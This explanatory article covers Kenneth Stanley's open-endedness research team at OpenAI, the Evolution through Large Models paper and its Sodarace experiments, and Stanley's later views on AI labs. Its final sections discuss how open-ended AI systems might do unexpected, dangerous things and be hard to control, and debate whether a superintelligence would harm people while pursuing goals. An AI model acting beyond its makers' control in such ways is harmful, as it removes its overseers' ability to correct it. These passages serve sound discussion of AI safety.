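# Kenneth Stanley's open-endedness team at OpenAI, 2020 to 2022

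## What Stanley's team at OpenAI set out to do

The computer scientist Kenneth Stanley led a research team on open-endedness at OpenAI from 2020 to 2022. A process is open-ended if it keeps producing new and interesting things, as natural evolution and human civilization do. Researchers in the field of open-endedness try to build such processes in software. The team's best-known publication, *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), by Lehman, Jain and colleagues, used a language model to propose changes to computer programs inside an evolutionary search. The paper drew on about fifteen years of Stanley's earlier research, some of it with Joel Lehman, and the team's aims are hard to follow without that background.

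### Evolutionary search and open-endedness

An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem, such as designs for a walking robot. It copies some of them with small random changes (mutation), scores the copies, and keeps the better ones as parents of the next generation (selection). The scoring rule, called the fitness function, usually measures how close a candidate comes to a goal. After thousands of generations, the population may contain designs that no engineer thought of. A candidate can be anything a computer can copy and alter, including a neural network or a program. When the candidates are programs, the method is called genetic programming.

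Most searches of this kind either solve their problem or get stuck within a few days. In *Open-endedness*, an essay for general readers, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) contrasted them with life on Earth, which they described as a single run of a single algorithm. That run has lasted billions of years and produced photosynthesis, the flight of birds and human intelligence without a restart. Their other example is civilization, in which people build new ideas on one another's.

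Lehman and colleagues distinguish weak from strong open-endedness. In weak open-endedness, discovery continues for a while and then levels off as the possibilities run out. In strong open-endedness, it never levels off, so an observer who came back after a million years would still find the products growing more interesting. They class every algorithm that existed in June 2022 as weakly open-ended. Stanley said on SuperDataScience's *Open-Ended A.I* (2022), a podcast episode from shortly after he left OpenAI, that such algorithms stay useful for a couple of days, or a couple of weeks at best.

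The word "interesting" makes the definition difficult to apply. In 1992 Mark Bedau, a researcher in artificial life, proposed a set of measurements for open-endedness, and a simulated world named Geb later scored well on them. Stanley and colleagues were not satisfied, because people who watched such worlds saw little more than creatures learning to chase each other or grow faster. They suspect that what counts as interesting is partly subjective, since the gears of a bicycle look like an innovation only in a world with hills, and only to someone who wants to climb them. The field therefore has no agreed test for open-endedness, although its goal is clear.

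### The case against objectives

Stanley's distinctive contribution to the field is an argument about goals, which grew out of Picbreeder, a website his laboratory launched in 2007 that let visitors breed pictures. A visitor chose an appealing image from a small set, the site generated altered copies of it, and the visitor chose again. Visitors could publish their results for others to breed further. The first images were simple blobs, but visitors eventually bred recognizable butterflies, skulls and cars. Stanley watched an image that looked like a pair of alien eyes turn into a car. He then noticed that nearly every interesting picture on the site had ancestors that looked like something else.

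He calls such ancestors stepping stones, meaning intermediate discoveries that make a later one possible, often without resembling it. Someone who had wanted a car from the start would have discarded the alien eyes. Stanley concluded from this that measuring progress toward an ambitious goal can lead a search away from it, which he calls the objective paradox. He illustrated this for SuperDataScience with a person who tries to reach the moon by climbing a mountain. The climber's measured distance to the moon shrinks all the way to the summit, but the climber gets no closer to finding a method that works.

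The claim can be tested, at least for pictures. *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) describes an automated search for six images that Picbreeder's users had already bred. The search used the site's algorithm but replaced the human chooser with a fitness function that scored similarity to the target image. Users had reached the skull in 74 generations of 15 candidates each. The automated search had 150 candidates per generation and up to 30,000 generations, and it failed in all 20 attempts. It also never reproduced the butterfly or a warped pattern that had taken users five generations. It reproduced a plain crescent in 11 of 20 runs and an eye in one.

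Woolley and Stanley argue that a fitness function that compared images more accurately would have made matters worse, because the early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye and a stricter score would have eliminated them sooner. This is convincing for any score based on resemblance, but it leaves open whether someone could write a useful score of another kind. It also does not separate the harm of having a target from the benefit of having a human chooser, who brings a lifetime of visual experience to each selection.

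The comparison is also uneven, because Picbreeder's users only had to find some picture worth publishing, while the automated search had to find one particular picture. Stanley's position depends on this difference. He told SuperDataScience that following what seems interesting raises the chance of finding something good, but that nobody can choose in advance what it will be.

Together with Lehman, then his doctoral student, Stanley turned the idea into an algorithm called novelty search. It selects for behaviour unlike what has been seen before, with no reward for reaching a goal. The programmer first decides how to describe a behaviour in numbers. The novelty of a candidate x is then its average distance from the k most similar behaviours, μ₁ to μₖ, in the current population and in an archive of earlier discoveries:

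ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Candidates with a high ρ become parents, and those above a threshold also enter the archive, which makes the search less likely to return to areas it has already explored.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested novelty search on a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends close to the exit. A small neural network steered the robot, and its behaviour was described only by where it stopped. In 39 of 40 runs, novelty search found a network that could reach the exit. A conventional search, which rewarded robots for stopping near the exit, succeeded in 3 of 40, and a control that picked parents at random succeeded in 4. The conventional search got stuck in the dead ends because leaving one meant moving away from the exit, which lowered the score. Novelty search didn't reward robots for crashing into the same wall again, so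 after the population had tried the easy ways to fail, it had to evolve networks that could steer.

The result depended partly on the maze being enclosed. When Lehman and Stanley opened it to the empty space outside, robots could stop in endless new places without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs and the conventional search in 2, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The experiments show that a sensible-looking score can be as useless as chance, but not that novelty can replace goals in general. Lehman and Stanley said plainly that novelty search was no panacea.

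Stanley also exempts modest goals from his argument, because he thinks objectives serve them well. In his view, a person who wants to get fitter should exercise and eat better, because millions of people have already found the steps. Lehman made the same distinction within his own field in the 2023 Clearer Thinking podcast episode *AI creativity and love (with Joel Lehman)*. He said a researcher can aim directly at a 3% gain on a benchmark, but can hardly aim at inventing the next great neural network architecture. However, a goal counts as modest when the steps to it are known, and people often learn whether they knew the steps only after they have tried. The argument is therefore more useful for explaining past failures than for deciding which of a laboratory's present goals to drop.

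### From new solutions to new problems

Searching for novelty alone is a poor method when an engineer also wants things that work. Quality diversity (QD) algorithms search for many different solutions, each as good as possible of its kind. A QD search for walking robots might return the best tall walker, the best low one and the best heavy one, where a conventional search would return only the best walker overall.

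These methods still run out of new things to find, because a maze has only so many places to stop and a robot only so many sensible ways to walk. Stanley and colleagues used trees and giraffes to explain what was missing. Trees were one solution to the problem of survival, and they created an opportunity for an animal that could eat from them. Novelty search and QD look for new solutions to problems a researcher has supplied, but a strongly open-ended process would have to produce new problems too.

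The last major step in that direction before OpenAI was POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Stanley and Lehman published in 2019 with Rui Wang and Jeff Clune, another specialist in evolutionary algorithms. POET generates learning environments along with their solutions. An enhanced version followed in 2020. Lehman and colleagues credit it with diverse and increasingly complex terrains for two-legged robots to cross, but they count it among the algorithms that slow down and eventually stop. Its encoding can describe any two-dimensional landscape, but they see no obvious way to extend it to other parts of an environment, such as a ladder.

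### The team and its members

Stanley received his doctorate from the University of Texas at Austin in 2004 for a method of evolving both the structure and the connection strengths of neural networks. He joined the University of Central Florida in 2006, where he and Lehman developed novelty search. In 2015 he co-founded Geometric Intelligence, an AI start-up, with Gary Marcus, Zoubin Ghahramani and Doug Bemis. Uber bought the company in late 2016 and turned it into Uber AI Labs, where Stanley became head of core AI research. He left both Uber and the university in 2020 to lead the open-endedness team at OpenAI. Lehman and Clune had also worked at Geometric Intelligence and Uber AI Labs before they went to OpenAI, so the three were continuing a collaboration of several years.

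The public record of the team is mostly job titles and one author list. Stanley's title was research science manager, according to the notes for *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, an undated Machine Learning Street Talk podcast episode from his time at OpenAI. Lehman's biography on Clearer Thinking describes him as "co-leading the Open-Endedness team" and gives the team's subject as algorithms that can innovate endlessly. It is unclear how the two men divided the leadership.

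Shawn Jain, Cathy Yeh, Jonathan Gordon and Kamal Ndousse wrote *Evolution through Large Models* with Lehman and Stanley. Ndousse had moved to Anthropic, a rival AI company, by the time the paper appeared, but according to a footnote he did the work at OpenAI. Lehman and colleagues also thank Glenn Powell for ideas he offered in team meetings. It is reasonable to infer that Jain, Yeh, Gordon and Ndousse all belonged to the team, but the author list alone does not establish this.

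Jeff Clune held a separate position at OpenAI in the same years, 2020 to 2022, and gives his title as research team leader. *Evolution through Large Models* thanks him in its acknowledgments for feedback and discussion but does not list him as an author. He, Stanley and Lehman published an article together in *Nature* in 2021, "First return, then explore". His CV lists the article but not where they did the work, so that evidence is not enough to credit it to Stanley's team.

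Stanley has given his own reasons why an AI company should want such a team. He told SuperDataScience that open-endedness is as grand a challenge as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the learning ability of a human being, but receives far less attention. He also thinks AGI requires open-endedness, because people invent new problems and pursue them, and a machine that could only repeat what people have already done would lack the most distinctive part of human intelligence. In an argument he called slightly weaker, he added that human minds came from evolution, an open-ended process, so producing a comparable machine may require an open-ended algorithm. Stanley gave this interview after leaving OpenAI, and the company may have had other reasons for hiring him.

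### Inventions as the missing ingredient

*Evolution through Large Models* presents both a method and a theory of what a strongly open-ended system would need. Lehman and colleagues observe that every artificial world so far has offered a finite set of experiences, so even a perfect search algorithm would stall once it had exhausted them. The environment itself must therefore be able to keep changing, and they ask what has kept the human environment changing for so long.

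Their answer is that people leave inventions in their environment, which they call detached conditional things (DCTs). A DCT is conditional because someone makes it in response to what they find around them, and detached because it exists apart from its maker and can outlast them. Each DCT changes the surroundings to which the next inventor responds. Doors give people a reason to invent keys, and locks and keys give them a reason to invent the lock pick. DCTs can transform an environment within a lifetime, whereas new species take many generations to evolve. On this theory, agents in an artificial world must be able to add inventions to it in response to those already there.

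Under the theory, agents need a medium in which they could build doors, lock picks and whatever comes after them. Earlier researchers had mostly written a special encoding for one fixed part of a world, such as the walls of a maze. Lehman and colleagues propose computer programs, because a program can in principle describe any artifact that a step-by-step procedure can assemble. Engineers already use code to lay out computer chips and control 3-D printers. A program can also itself be an invention that other agents could run or build on.

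This moves the difficulty to the inventor. An agent with no experience of a domain will almost never write a program that works there, and without an occasional success it has nothing to learn from. It needs a first collection of working examples, which a new domain doesn't have. The team intended to produce one through evolutionary search, with a language model making the mutations.

Much of the theory rests on analogy with human history, and Lehman and colleagues present it as a possible theory. Natural evolution is a problem for any stronger claim, because it was open-ended for billions of years before people invented anything. During that time, living things played the role that the theory assigns to inventions, as trees did for giraffes. DCTs may therefore speed up an open-ended process without being necessary for one. Unlimited room in a medium also doesn't guarantee that anything interesting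 will fill it. Stanley and colleagues made a similar point about mazes in 2017, when they wrote that a search can keep generating jittery new paths almost forever that nobody would care to watch.

The experiment in the paper tested a small part of this theory. The team trained a language model to take a terrain and write a program that builds a walking robot suited to it, which is a simple form of conditional invention. The rest of the theory remained a proposal, including the claim that inventions accumulating in a shared world would keep discovery going. Lehman and colleagues describe the test domain as simplified and not open-ended, and say that its robots could serve as DCTs only in a more ambitious future experiment. The terrains stayed as the researchers had designed them, and no robot became part of another robot's surroundings.

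## How "Evolution through Large Models" worked and what it found

Genetic programming needs only a starting program and a way to score the results, so in principle it could produce the first working examples that the team's theory requires. Its weak point was the mutation operator, the procedure that modifies an existing program to create a new candidate. Evolution through Large Models (ELM) uses a language model as the mutation operator, and the researchers can retrain the model on the changes that worked.

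### Why random changes to code usually fail

Many genetic programming systems represent a program as a tree, in which an instruction such as "add" has a branch for each thing it adds. A standard operator, subtree mutation, picks a random point in the tree and replaces everything below it with random code. The result can obey the grammar of the programming language and still make no sense. Suppose a program stores the corners of a robot under the name "sides" and uses that name in six later lines. A human programmer changing the name would change all seven lines together, but a mutation might change it only where the program first defines it. The later lines would then refer to something that doesn't exist, and the program would crash.

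Software is less fragile than this example suggests. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues randomly deleted, copied or swapped pieces of code in 22 programs. On average, 36.8% of the altered programs still passed all their tests. The researchers also planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 variants of each that still passed the tests. For eight of the programs, at least one variant happened to repair the bug. But most changes that don't affect test results do nothing interesting, and evolution needs changes that make a program do something new.

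Such changes often require several edits at once, and random mutation is worst at making these. If a mutation makes each necessary edit with probability p, independently of the others, it makes all k of them with probability pᵏ. If p were one in a hundred, for example, five coordinated edits would occur together about once in ten billion attempts.

### How a diff model edits a program

A diff records an edit to a file by listing the lines to remove and the lines to add. Programmers who share code on sites such as GitHub save their work as a series of these edits, called commits, each with a short message describing the change. A diff model is a language model trained on commits. Given a file and a message, it writes a diff that a programmer might have made. Its training data contains many commits in which a programmer renames a variable everywhere it appears, so the model tends to do this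 too.

OpenAI did not release the model that the team used. The fullest public account of how to build such a model is *Diff Models* (2023), a post from the open research group CarperAI that Lehman co-wrote. The group further trained existing code-writing models on data from 19 million commits. Each training example contained the file's name, its contents before the change, the commit message and the diff. The best versions were trained only on their errors in predicting the diff, a technique that CarperAI took from the ELM paper. Otherwise, training also teaches the model to reproduce the original file, which is unnecessary because the file is always supplied as input. CarperAI credits earlier work on diff models at OpenAI to Alex Ray and Sam McCandlish in 2020, so the team seems to have adapted an existing tool to evolution.

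In the team's main experiment, every program contained a function named make_walker, which built a robot. For each mutation, the system picked one of three commit messages at random: "Changed make_walker function" (40% probability), "Changed parameters in make_walker function" (30%), or "Small change to make_walker function" (30%). The model's output was also partly random, so the same program and message could lead to many different edits.

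The model's task was to propose changes that made sense as code, and the search selected which to keep. None of the messages included a request for a faster or unusual robot.

### The 4-Parity test

Lehman and colleagues first tested the mutation operator on its own, without any search. They planted up to five bugs in a short Python function that computes the parity of four bits (whether the number of ones is odd or even). A mutation succeeded if it repaired all the bugs in one step.

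Ordinary mutation got worse quickly as the number of bugs rose. With five bugs, it made no repair in 100,000 trials. A diff model with 300 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) could fix all five. General-purpose models available through OpenAI's programming interface did better still. The team used some of these by putting the faulty code in a prompt, and others through an edit mode that accepts a text and an instruction for changing it. A model therefore didn't need special training on diffs to be a good mutation operator.

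The comparison somewhat overstates the language models' advantage. An evolutionary search doesn't normally have to make five repairs in one step, because it can keep a partial repair and build on it if the fitness function rewards partial success. Parity is also a textbook exercise, so the models' training data probably included correct versions of the function, while the random operator had only the broken one to work with.

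CarperAI repeated the test with its own models, which had 350 million, 2 billion and 6 billion parameters. They could also repair the parity function, and the larger ones did so more often. The group then tried 1,000 real and artificial bugs from code on GitHub, and the success rates fell to 1.7%, 3.9% and 4.8%. A repair counted only if the text matched the correct function exactly, but the ordinary code models that CarperAI had started from scored 2.0%, 3.8% and 4.5% under the same rule. The parity result is good evidence that a language model can make several coordinated changes to a simple function, but weak evidence of how often such a model can repair unfamiliar code.

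### Evolving robots in Sodarace

For the main experiment, the team needed a domain that the model could not have memorized, so they chose Sodarace, a two-dimensional simulation of walking robots called Sodaracers. The model's training data included a great deal of Python, but no programs that built Sodaracers. A Sodaracer consists of point masses ("joints" in the team's code) connected by springs ("muscles"). Some springs keep a fixed length, while others lengthen and shorten rhythmically, which moves the robot.

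The researchers wrote the starting programs, or seeds, by hand. The Square seed places four joints at the corners of a square and a fifth in the middle. Muscles run along the sides and from each corner to the center, and three of the central muscles oscillate. The Radial seed arranges its joints in a circle. Another seed follows Stanley's earlier work on evolving patterns and uses a mathematical function of the joints' positions to decide which ones to connect.

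The search used MAP-Elites, a quality diversity algorithm that Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user chooses a few features in which solutions can differ and divides each into intervals to form a grid. The algorithm keeps the best solution found so far in each cell. For Sodarace, the features were the robot's height, width and mass, each divided into 12 intervals, for a total of 1,728 cells. A robot's score was the distance it traveled in the simulator.

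After the seed has entered the grid, the search repeats four steps:

1. It picks an occupied cell at random and copies the program there.
2. It picks one of the three commit messages, and the diff model edits the copy.
3. It runs the edited program. If a valid robot results, the simulator measures its height, width and mass, which determine its cell, and the distance it travels.
4. If that cell is empty, or if its occupant traveled less far, the new program takes the cell. Otherwise the search discards it.

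One mutation of the Square seed might go as follows. All the numbers except the seed's original dimensions are invented for illustration. The seed draws a square 10 units on a side, and its robot travels 20 units. The search picks the message about changing parameters, and the diff model changes the width from 10 to 16 and moves the central joint to match. The new program runs and builds a rectangular robot, which travels only 14 units. MAP-Elites keeps this robot because it belongs in a cell for wider robots that is still empty, whereas a conventional search would probably reject it as worse than its parent. If a later mutation produces a robot for the same cell that travels 17 units, that robot replaces the first one.

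The slower rectangle can now have descendants, and one of them may be the fastest robot in a distant part of the grid. Mouret and Clune argue that this is often why MAP-Elites finds better solutions than a separate search for each cell would. This process also puts Stanley's idea of stepping stones to practical use.

Mouret and Clune's standard version begins with randomly generated solutions. Random Python almost never builds a robot, so ELM needs at least one working program to start from.

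The grid also limits what the search can discover. Mouret and Clune point out that some cells may stay empty because no solution fits them, or because the search never finds one. In Sodarace, two robots with entirely different ways of walking compete for the same cell if they have similar dimensions. Once the search has filled every cell it can reach, it can only improve the solutions in those cells, no matter which model makes the mutations.

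### Stage 1: generating the examples

The experiment had three stages. In the first, the team ran the search three times from each seed, and each run evaluated 1,024,000 programs. The domain had started with a few handwritten programs, and the searches produced hundreds of thousands of working ones.

The researchers also trained the diff model further on the edits that the search had accepted into the grid. Searches did better with the retrained model than with the original. This matters for the theory because an operator that learns from its own successes might keep a search productive for longer. However, the retrained model benefited from the earlier searches, so a fair account of the compute it required would include them.

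The main text of the paper reports no Sodarace search with ordinary mutation, so the language model's contribution to the result can't be separated from that of MAP-Elites, the simulator and a million attempts per run. The parity test suggests that the model contributed a great deal, but many useful changes to a Sodaracer are simpler than repairing five bugs. For example, a random operator can make a robot wider by replacing one number.

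Later work has not closed this gap in Sodarace. *Language Model Crossover* (Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) used the same domain and the same three features, with ordinary prompted models. About 30% of the programs from its largest model built valid robots, but its Sodarace experiments also compared language models only with one another. The comparison does exist for other problems. In *EvoMO-SR* (2026), a system that evolves mathematical formulas to fit data, replacing the language model's mutations with subtree mutation made the formulas less accurate on two datasets. That supports the general idea but doesn't show how large the benefit is for walking robots.

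A language model's bias toward typical code may also narrow a search. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models mutate small programs 300 times in a row and kept every valid result, without selection. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a program structure that had already appeared. The models mostly swapped details within the same few templates, which subtree mutation did not do to a comparable degree. The experiment used newer models and a much smaller programming language than Python, so its numbers don't carry over to ELM. But it suggests that ELM depended on MAP-Elites for variety, because MAP-Elites adds any robot with new dimensions to its grid, however rarely the model produces one.

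### Stage 2: learning to write walkers directly

Stage 1 produced a collection of programs, but anyone who wanted a new robot still had to run a search. In stage 2, the team trained language models on the collection so that the models could write Sodaracer programs directly.

A full grid holds only 1,728 programs, which is too few for this purpose, so the researchers also used programs from the history of the searches. They filtered these by how well each robot performed compared with the best of its kind. A looser filter left 280,000 programs, and a stricter one left 95,000. They left out the Radial seed, so the later stages don't show whether the whole procedure would work from any reasonable starting program.

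The models ranged from 0.1 million to 680 million parameters. Larger models did better up to about 85 million parameters, with no clear gain beyond that. This is probably because Sodaracer programs are short and similar enough for a fairly small model to learn everything useful in the data. The result doesn't show how large a model a richer domain would need.

Models that had not first been trained on general code did worse, even though they learned from the same Sodaracer programs. Writing a good walker therefore takes some ordinary programming knowledge. Lehman and colleagues describe ELM as a way to work in a domain with no training data. This is accurate for Sodarace, but both the mutations and the new models relied on a vast amount of human code from elsewhere.

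### Stage 3: fitting a walker to a terrain

The stage 2 models wrote robots without any information about where the robots would walk. Stage 3 added the terrain as an input.

A language model processes words as lists of numbers, so the team had to convert the terrain into the same form. It tried two methods. In one, each terrain had its own code, which the model learned to associate with suitable robots. In the other, a second neural network converted a picture of the terrain into numbers. The first method is simpler, but it can't handle a new terrain because the model hasn't learned what that terrain's code means. The second could in principle work on terrain that wasn't in the training data.

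The team then trained the model by reinforcement learning. The model received a terrain and wrote a program to build a robot, which the simulator placed on that terrain. The reward was the distance the robot traveled, with a penalty for programs that did not build a valid robot. Training made the model more likely to write programs that earned high rewards. After stages 1 and 2, the model could already write enough working programs for these rewards to be informative.

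The model learned to write different robots for different terrains, but the terrains were few and simple, with obstacles such as walls, bumps and a tunnel. Training was also unstable, so a procedure that worked in one setting could fail in another.

The researchers compared stage 3 with a demanding baseline, plain trial and error. They had the model from before reinforcement learning write 1,024 programs without knowing the terrain, then picked the robot that traveled farthest on each terrain. Compared with these robots, the gains from stage 3 were small on some terrains and absent on others. Stage 2 had evidently produced enough variety that the sample usually included a suitable robot. When a simulation takes seconds, testing a thousand candidates is a reasonable alternative to a difficult training procedure. Stage 3 would be more useful where each test is expensive, as with physical robots,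 but the team did not try this.

### What the team claimed

Lehman and colleagues claim that ELM can create a body of working examples in a new domain and that these examples can train a model to respond to its surroundings. The Sodarace results support both claims, though reinforcement learning added little to the second. The results come from only one domain, where a simulator could score a million robots automatically and a person could write a working seed in a few dozen lines, and many domains lack both of these advantages.

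"Evolution through Large Models" makes a more cautious claim about open-endedness. It presents ELM as a possible way to start an open-ended process, not as an open-ended system. It also suggests that a model retrained on its own successful mutations might avoid some of the limits of older searches. The gain from retraining the diff model is encouraging for this proposal, but the experiment did not continue the cycle long enough to show whether such gains continue or soon level off.

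## Stanley's departure and his later views on AI labs and safety

Stanley left OpenAI in mid-2022. *Evolution through Large Models* still listed him at the company in June. A footnote in the paper mentions Ndousse's move to Anthropic, so the paper would probably have mentioned Stanley's departure too if he had already left. In a SuperDataScience interview published on September 20, the host said Stanley had "recently left".

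### The reasons he gave

Stanley first announced publicly in that interview that he was starting a company. The idea came from readers of *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, the 2015 book in which he and Lehman extended their case against objectives from algorithms to people and institutions. Readers had told him how they tried to make lucky discoveries more likely in their own lives and companies, and he decided to build a "serendipity network" that would help people make such discoveries through one another. He reasoned that a stepping stone is useful only if it reaches someone who can build on it. Once there are millions of them, nobody can look at them all, and the main difficulty is getting each one to the right person.

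Stanley also wanted to keep people at the center of what AI does. Image generators could by then produce in seconds what might have taken a professional days, and he found AI's progress both exciting and "gravely concerning". He said that a generator trained on all existing art is good at blending it, but that if human artists stopped working as a result, there would be nothing new. He hoped AI would instead help people carry out ideas they lacked the skill to realize alone.

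More than two years later, Stanley added a reason that he had not given in 2022. He told Liron Shapira, a podcast host who believes that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, that concern about the dangers of AI was a big part of why he had stopped doing machine learning research (Doom Debates, *Debate with a former OpenAI Research Team Lead*, 2025). He had felt bad because he wasn't sure he could be proud of the work, and he wanted to step back and settle what he believed. Since he gave up AI research when he left OpenAI, this concern probably explains part of his departure. But he was talking about the field and his own part in it, so his remarks are not evidence of a dispute with the company.

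When Stanley left OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave him advice, according to the notes for Machine Learning Street Talk's *Kenneth Stanley created a new social network based on serendipity and divergence*. ZDNET's *Anxiety-free social media?* reported that Altman also backed Stanley's new company, so the two seem to have parted on good terms.

### The team after Stanley

Lehman had left OpenAI by 2023, when Clearer Thinking described his work there in the past tense. The team had therefore lost both of its known leaders. The public record does not show whether OpenAI closed the team, merged it into another group or found someone else to run it.

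The best evidence of the team's influence inside OpenAI is a short exchange on Doom Debates. Shapira asked whether the open-endedness research had merged with the company's language model program, and Stanley said that it had "to some extent". He then described the company's reasoning, which he said was not necessarily his own. Language models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, and if that runs out, developers will need another source of good data, which an open-ended process could provide. Stanley later said he doubted that open-endedness was a big part of how OpenAI builds its models.

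ELM fits this description because the team used its searches to produce training data. But Stanley's answer does not make clear whether OpenAI used the team's methods in a product or only saw a common purpose in the two lines of research. He had left the company about two years earlier, so he may not have known what it later did with the work.

### Maven and Lila Sciences

Stanley's company became Maven, a social network on which people followed interests instead of other people. It had no likes or follower counts, and it used AI to work out what users wanted. Maven raised its first funding in 2023 and opened to the public in May 2024. Stanley stepped down as chief executive that August, saying that the company could not reach the growth investors wanted before putting in more money. Maven was founded on distrust of numerical targets, but its slow growth may have been a fair sign that too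 few people wanted the product. By 2025 he had returned to AI research at Lila Sciences, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that applies AI to scientific discovery. As its senior vice president of open-endedness, he leads development of AI methods for continual discovery, according to Lila Sciences' *Kenneth Stanley, PhD*.

### How company incentives affect exploratory research

Stanley set out his views on research organizations in a conversation with Samuel Arbesman, scientist-in-residence at the venture capital firm Lux Capital. The Orthogonal Bet first released it in July 2025 as *Kenneth Stanley on the Disruptive Power of Open-Endedness*, and Lux Capital's *The future of science in an age of spending cuts* includes a transcript. Stanley was speaking about industry in general and did not give these views as his reason for leaving OpenAI.

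He began by asking why a profitable company should pay for exploratory research. Such a company can lose its business to a newcomer that does something radically different. A research group free to pursue unlikely ideas offers some protection, because it may find the newcomer's idea first. The company undermines this protection if it holds the group to its ordinary targets, because those usually concern the existing business.

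Many companies promise researchers this freedom and then unintentionally take it away. The researchers still have annual reviews, and bonuses and promotions still go to people whose work visibly helps the company. Researchers respond to those rewards, whatever their managers say about basic research. Stanley imagined a researcher whose unconventional project still doesn't work after a year, and who sits in the cafeteria every day next to colleagues whose projects are thriving. That person may lose courage even if nobody complains. Other employees may also resent a group that seems to be playing with toys at their expense. Stanley thinks only top leadership can protect such a group, but chief executives have little time to think about how a research lab should work and tend to rely on instinct.

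Stanley still accepts some limits on what researchers work on. In his example, an AI lab can refuse to support finger painting unless someone explains what it has to do with AI. He calls such a rule a constraint. It limits the subject of the research, whereas an objective would specify the result.

A lab or public funder would still have to decide which projects to support. Funding agencies usually send a proposal to a panel of experts and favor those the panel agrees on. Stanley thinks this works against research at the edge of knowledge, because that is where experts start to disagree. His alternatives include giving each reviewer very few votes and letting a single vote fund a project, or looking for proposals so exciting that other researchers would sacrifice something of their own to see them go ahead. He presented these as experiments worth trying, but they could go wrong, since a brilliant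 proposal and a merely eccentric one might each have a single passionate supporter.

### Convergence among the frontier labs

Stanley applied the same reasoning to frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. He recalled that AI research organizations once had separate teams for statistical methods, neural networks and other approaches. The success of large language models then drew resources into one approach. Stanley considered this a rational response to a real breakthrough, but by 2025 he thought it had probably gone too far. One sign, in his view, was that the labs' chief executives tended to describe the future in the same terms. He named Yann LeCun, then at Meta, as an exception.

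Stanley worried that the objective paradox applied to the whole AI industry. The labs measure progress with benchmarks, and by following rising scores they might all be heading toward the same dead end. To escape it, they might have to go back a few steps, but he did not think the field would have to start over. The new direction might still use deep learning or even language models.

When Arbesman asked which unconventional ideas deserved more attention, Stanley recommended open-endedness but kept his best specific ideas to himself. He said his argument didn't depend on naming an alternative, because the route to solving a complex problem is almost always winding. This makes the argument hard to test, and it isn't clear what evidence would refute it. Further gains from the labs' approach would not, because Stanley granted that it was still producing gains. He also acknowledged that the labs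 had not fully converged. Google DeepMind had its own open-endedness team, led by Tim Rocktäschel.

Stanley called the advantages of large labs formidable. They can try a radical idea and pursue it for a long time, which such ideas often need. In the 1980s and 1990s, many researchers thought neural networks had little future, and the technology succeeded because some people kept working on it anyway. University researchers have more freedom than those in industry but less computing power, and they spend much of their time applying for grants. At a start-up, the whole company works on the unconventional idea, so its researchers do not have to compete with more successful colleagues, but the company may run out of money before the idea works.

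Scarcity might also push a start-up to find a much cheaper way of building AI. Stanley mentioned a reply from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that cheaper methods still favor the large labs, which can scale them up further. Stanley thought the labs would be in more trouble if the new method made their existing infrastructure obsolete. His case for persistence is weaker because it relies on neural networks, an idea that succeeded. People also persisted with ideas that never worked, and a lab can't learn from the history of neural networks how to distinguish the two in advance.

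### Controlling an open-ended system

In 2022, the host of SuperDataScience asked Stanley how anyone could stop an open-ended algorithm from doing something dangerous. Stanley agreed that the risk was real, since a large model with an added drive toward novelty would do things its makers did not expect. But he argued that the problem would arise even if researchers avoided such algorithms, because people and capable AI systems working side by side would respond to each other's ideas, and every response would provide material for the next. He said civilization was already open-ended in this way and AI would become part of it. He therefore wanted researchers to study control early, in small enclosed experiments where mistakes would do little harm.

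This is a good argument for research on control, but a weaker one for building better open-ended algorithms, which could make the wider process faster and harder to manage. Small experiments may also miss the most serious difficulties, because a safeguard that works on a search that stalls within weeks might fail on one that never stalls.

Stanley believes safety depends on the choice of constraints. Every useful open-ended system has constraints, because without them it would produce random variations, nearly all of them worthless. In natural evolution, the constraint is that organisms must reproduce or their lineage ends. Stanley asked listeners to imagine that a god gave offspring to every organism above a certain mass, whether or not it could reproduce. Big, inert blobs would then do well, and life would be much less interesting. He concluded that evolution is so inventive partly because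 reproduction is so demanding.

He nevertheless described a trade-off in which tighter safety constraints leave less room for creativity, and too much safety makes a system stagnate. He did not say where the balance should lie. His own example suggests a less simple relationship, because the looser rule in the imaginary world leads to less creativity. How much a constraint limits creativity depends on which possibilities it removes. A rule that excluded only dangerous inventions would do little to limit creativity, but someone would have to recognize those inventions before they did harm, which is difficult because open-ended systems are hard to predict.

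Adrien Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman had written about this tension two years earlier, in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020). They argued that open-ended search has safety problems of its own, and asked whether people can control its creativity in a productive and predictable way. They proposed a set of research questions that they thought the field of artificial life could help answer. Stanley saw the same conflict between control and creativity, but his interview answer was more general and did not include a research plan.

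### The debate with Liron Shapira

On Doom Debates, Stanley said he expects a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to explore whatever interests it without a final goal in mind, because he thinks AGI requires open-endedness. He thinks many arguments for catastrophic risk are mistaken in assuming that such a system would pursue some goal with extreme efficiency and harm people who got in the way.

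Shapira objected that even natural evolution works by optimization. If light-sensitive cells help an animal survive, mutations that make them more sensitive will tend to spread. Stanley agreed that this happens on a small scale but denied that it explains the diversity of life. Bacteria far outweigh people in total and have more offspring, so by those measures evolution has made no progress since bacteria. He also pointed to bilateral symmetry, the matching left and right sides of an animal's body. It was an early step toward human intelligence, but intelligence tests on the first flatworms would not have shown any progress. Stanley calls survival and reproduction a constraint rather than an objective, because an objective is something not yet achieved and the first cell already survived and reproduced.

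These points about evolution are reasonable but provide weak evidence about a superintelligence. Evolution cannot plan, so its lack of a destination doesn't show that a system that can plan would also lack one.

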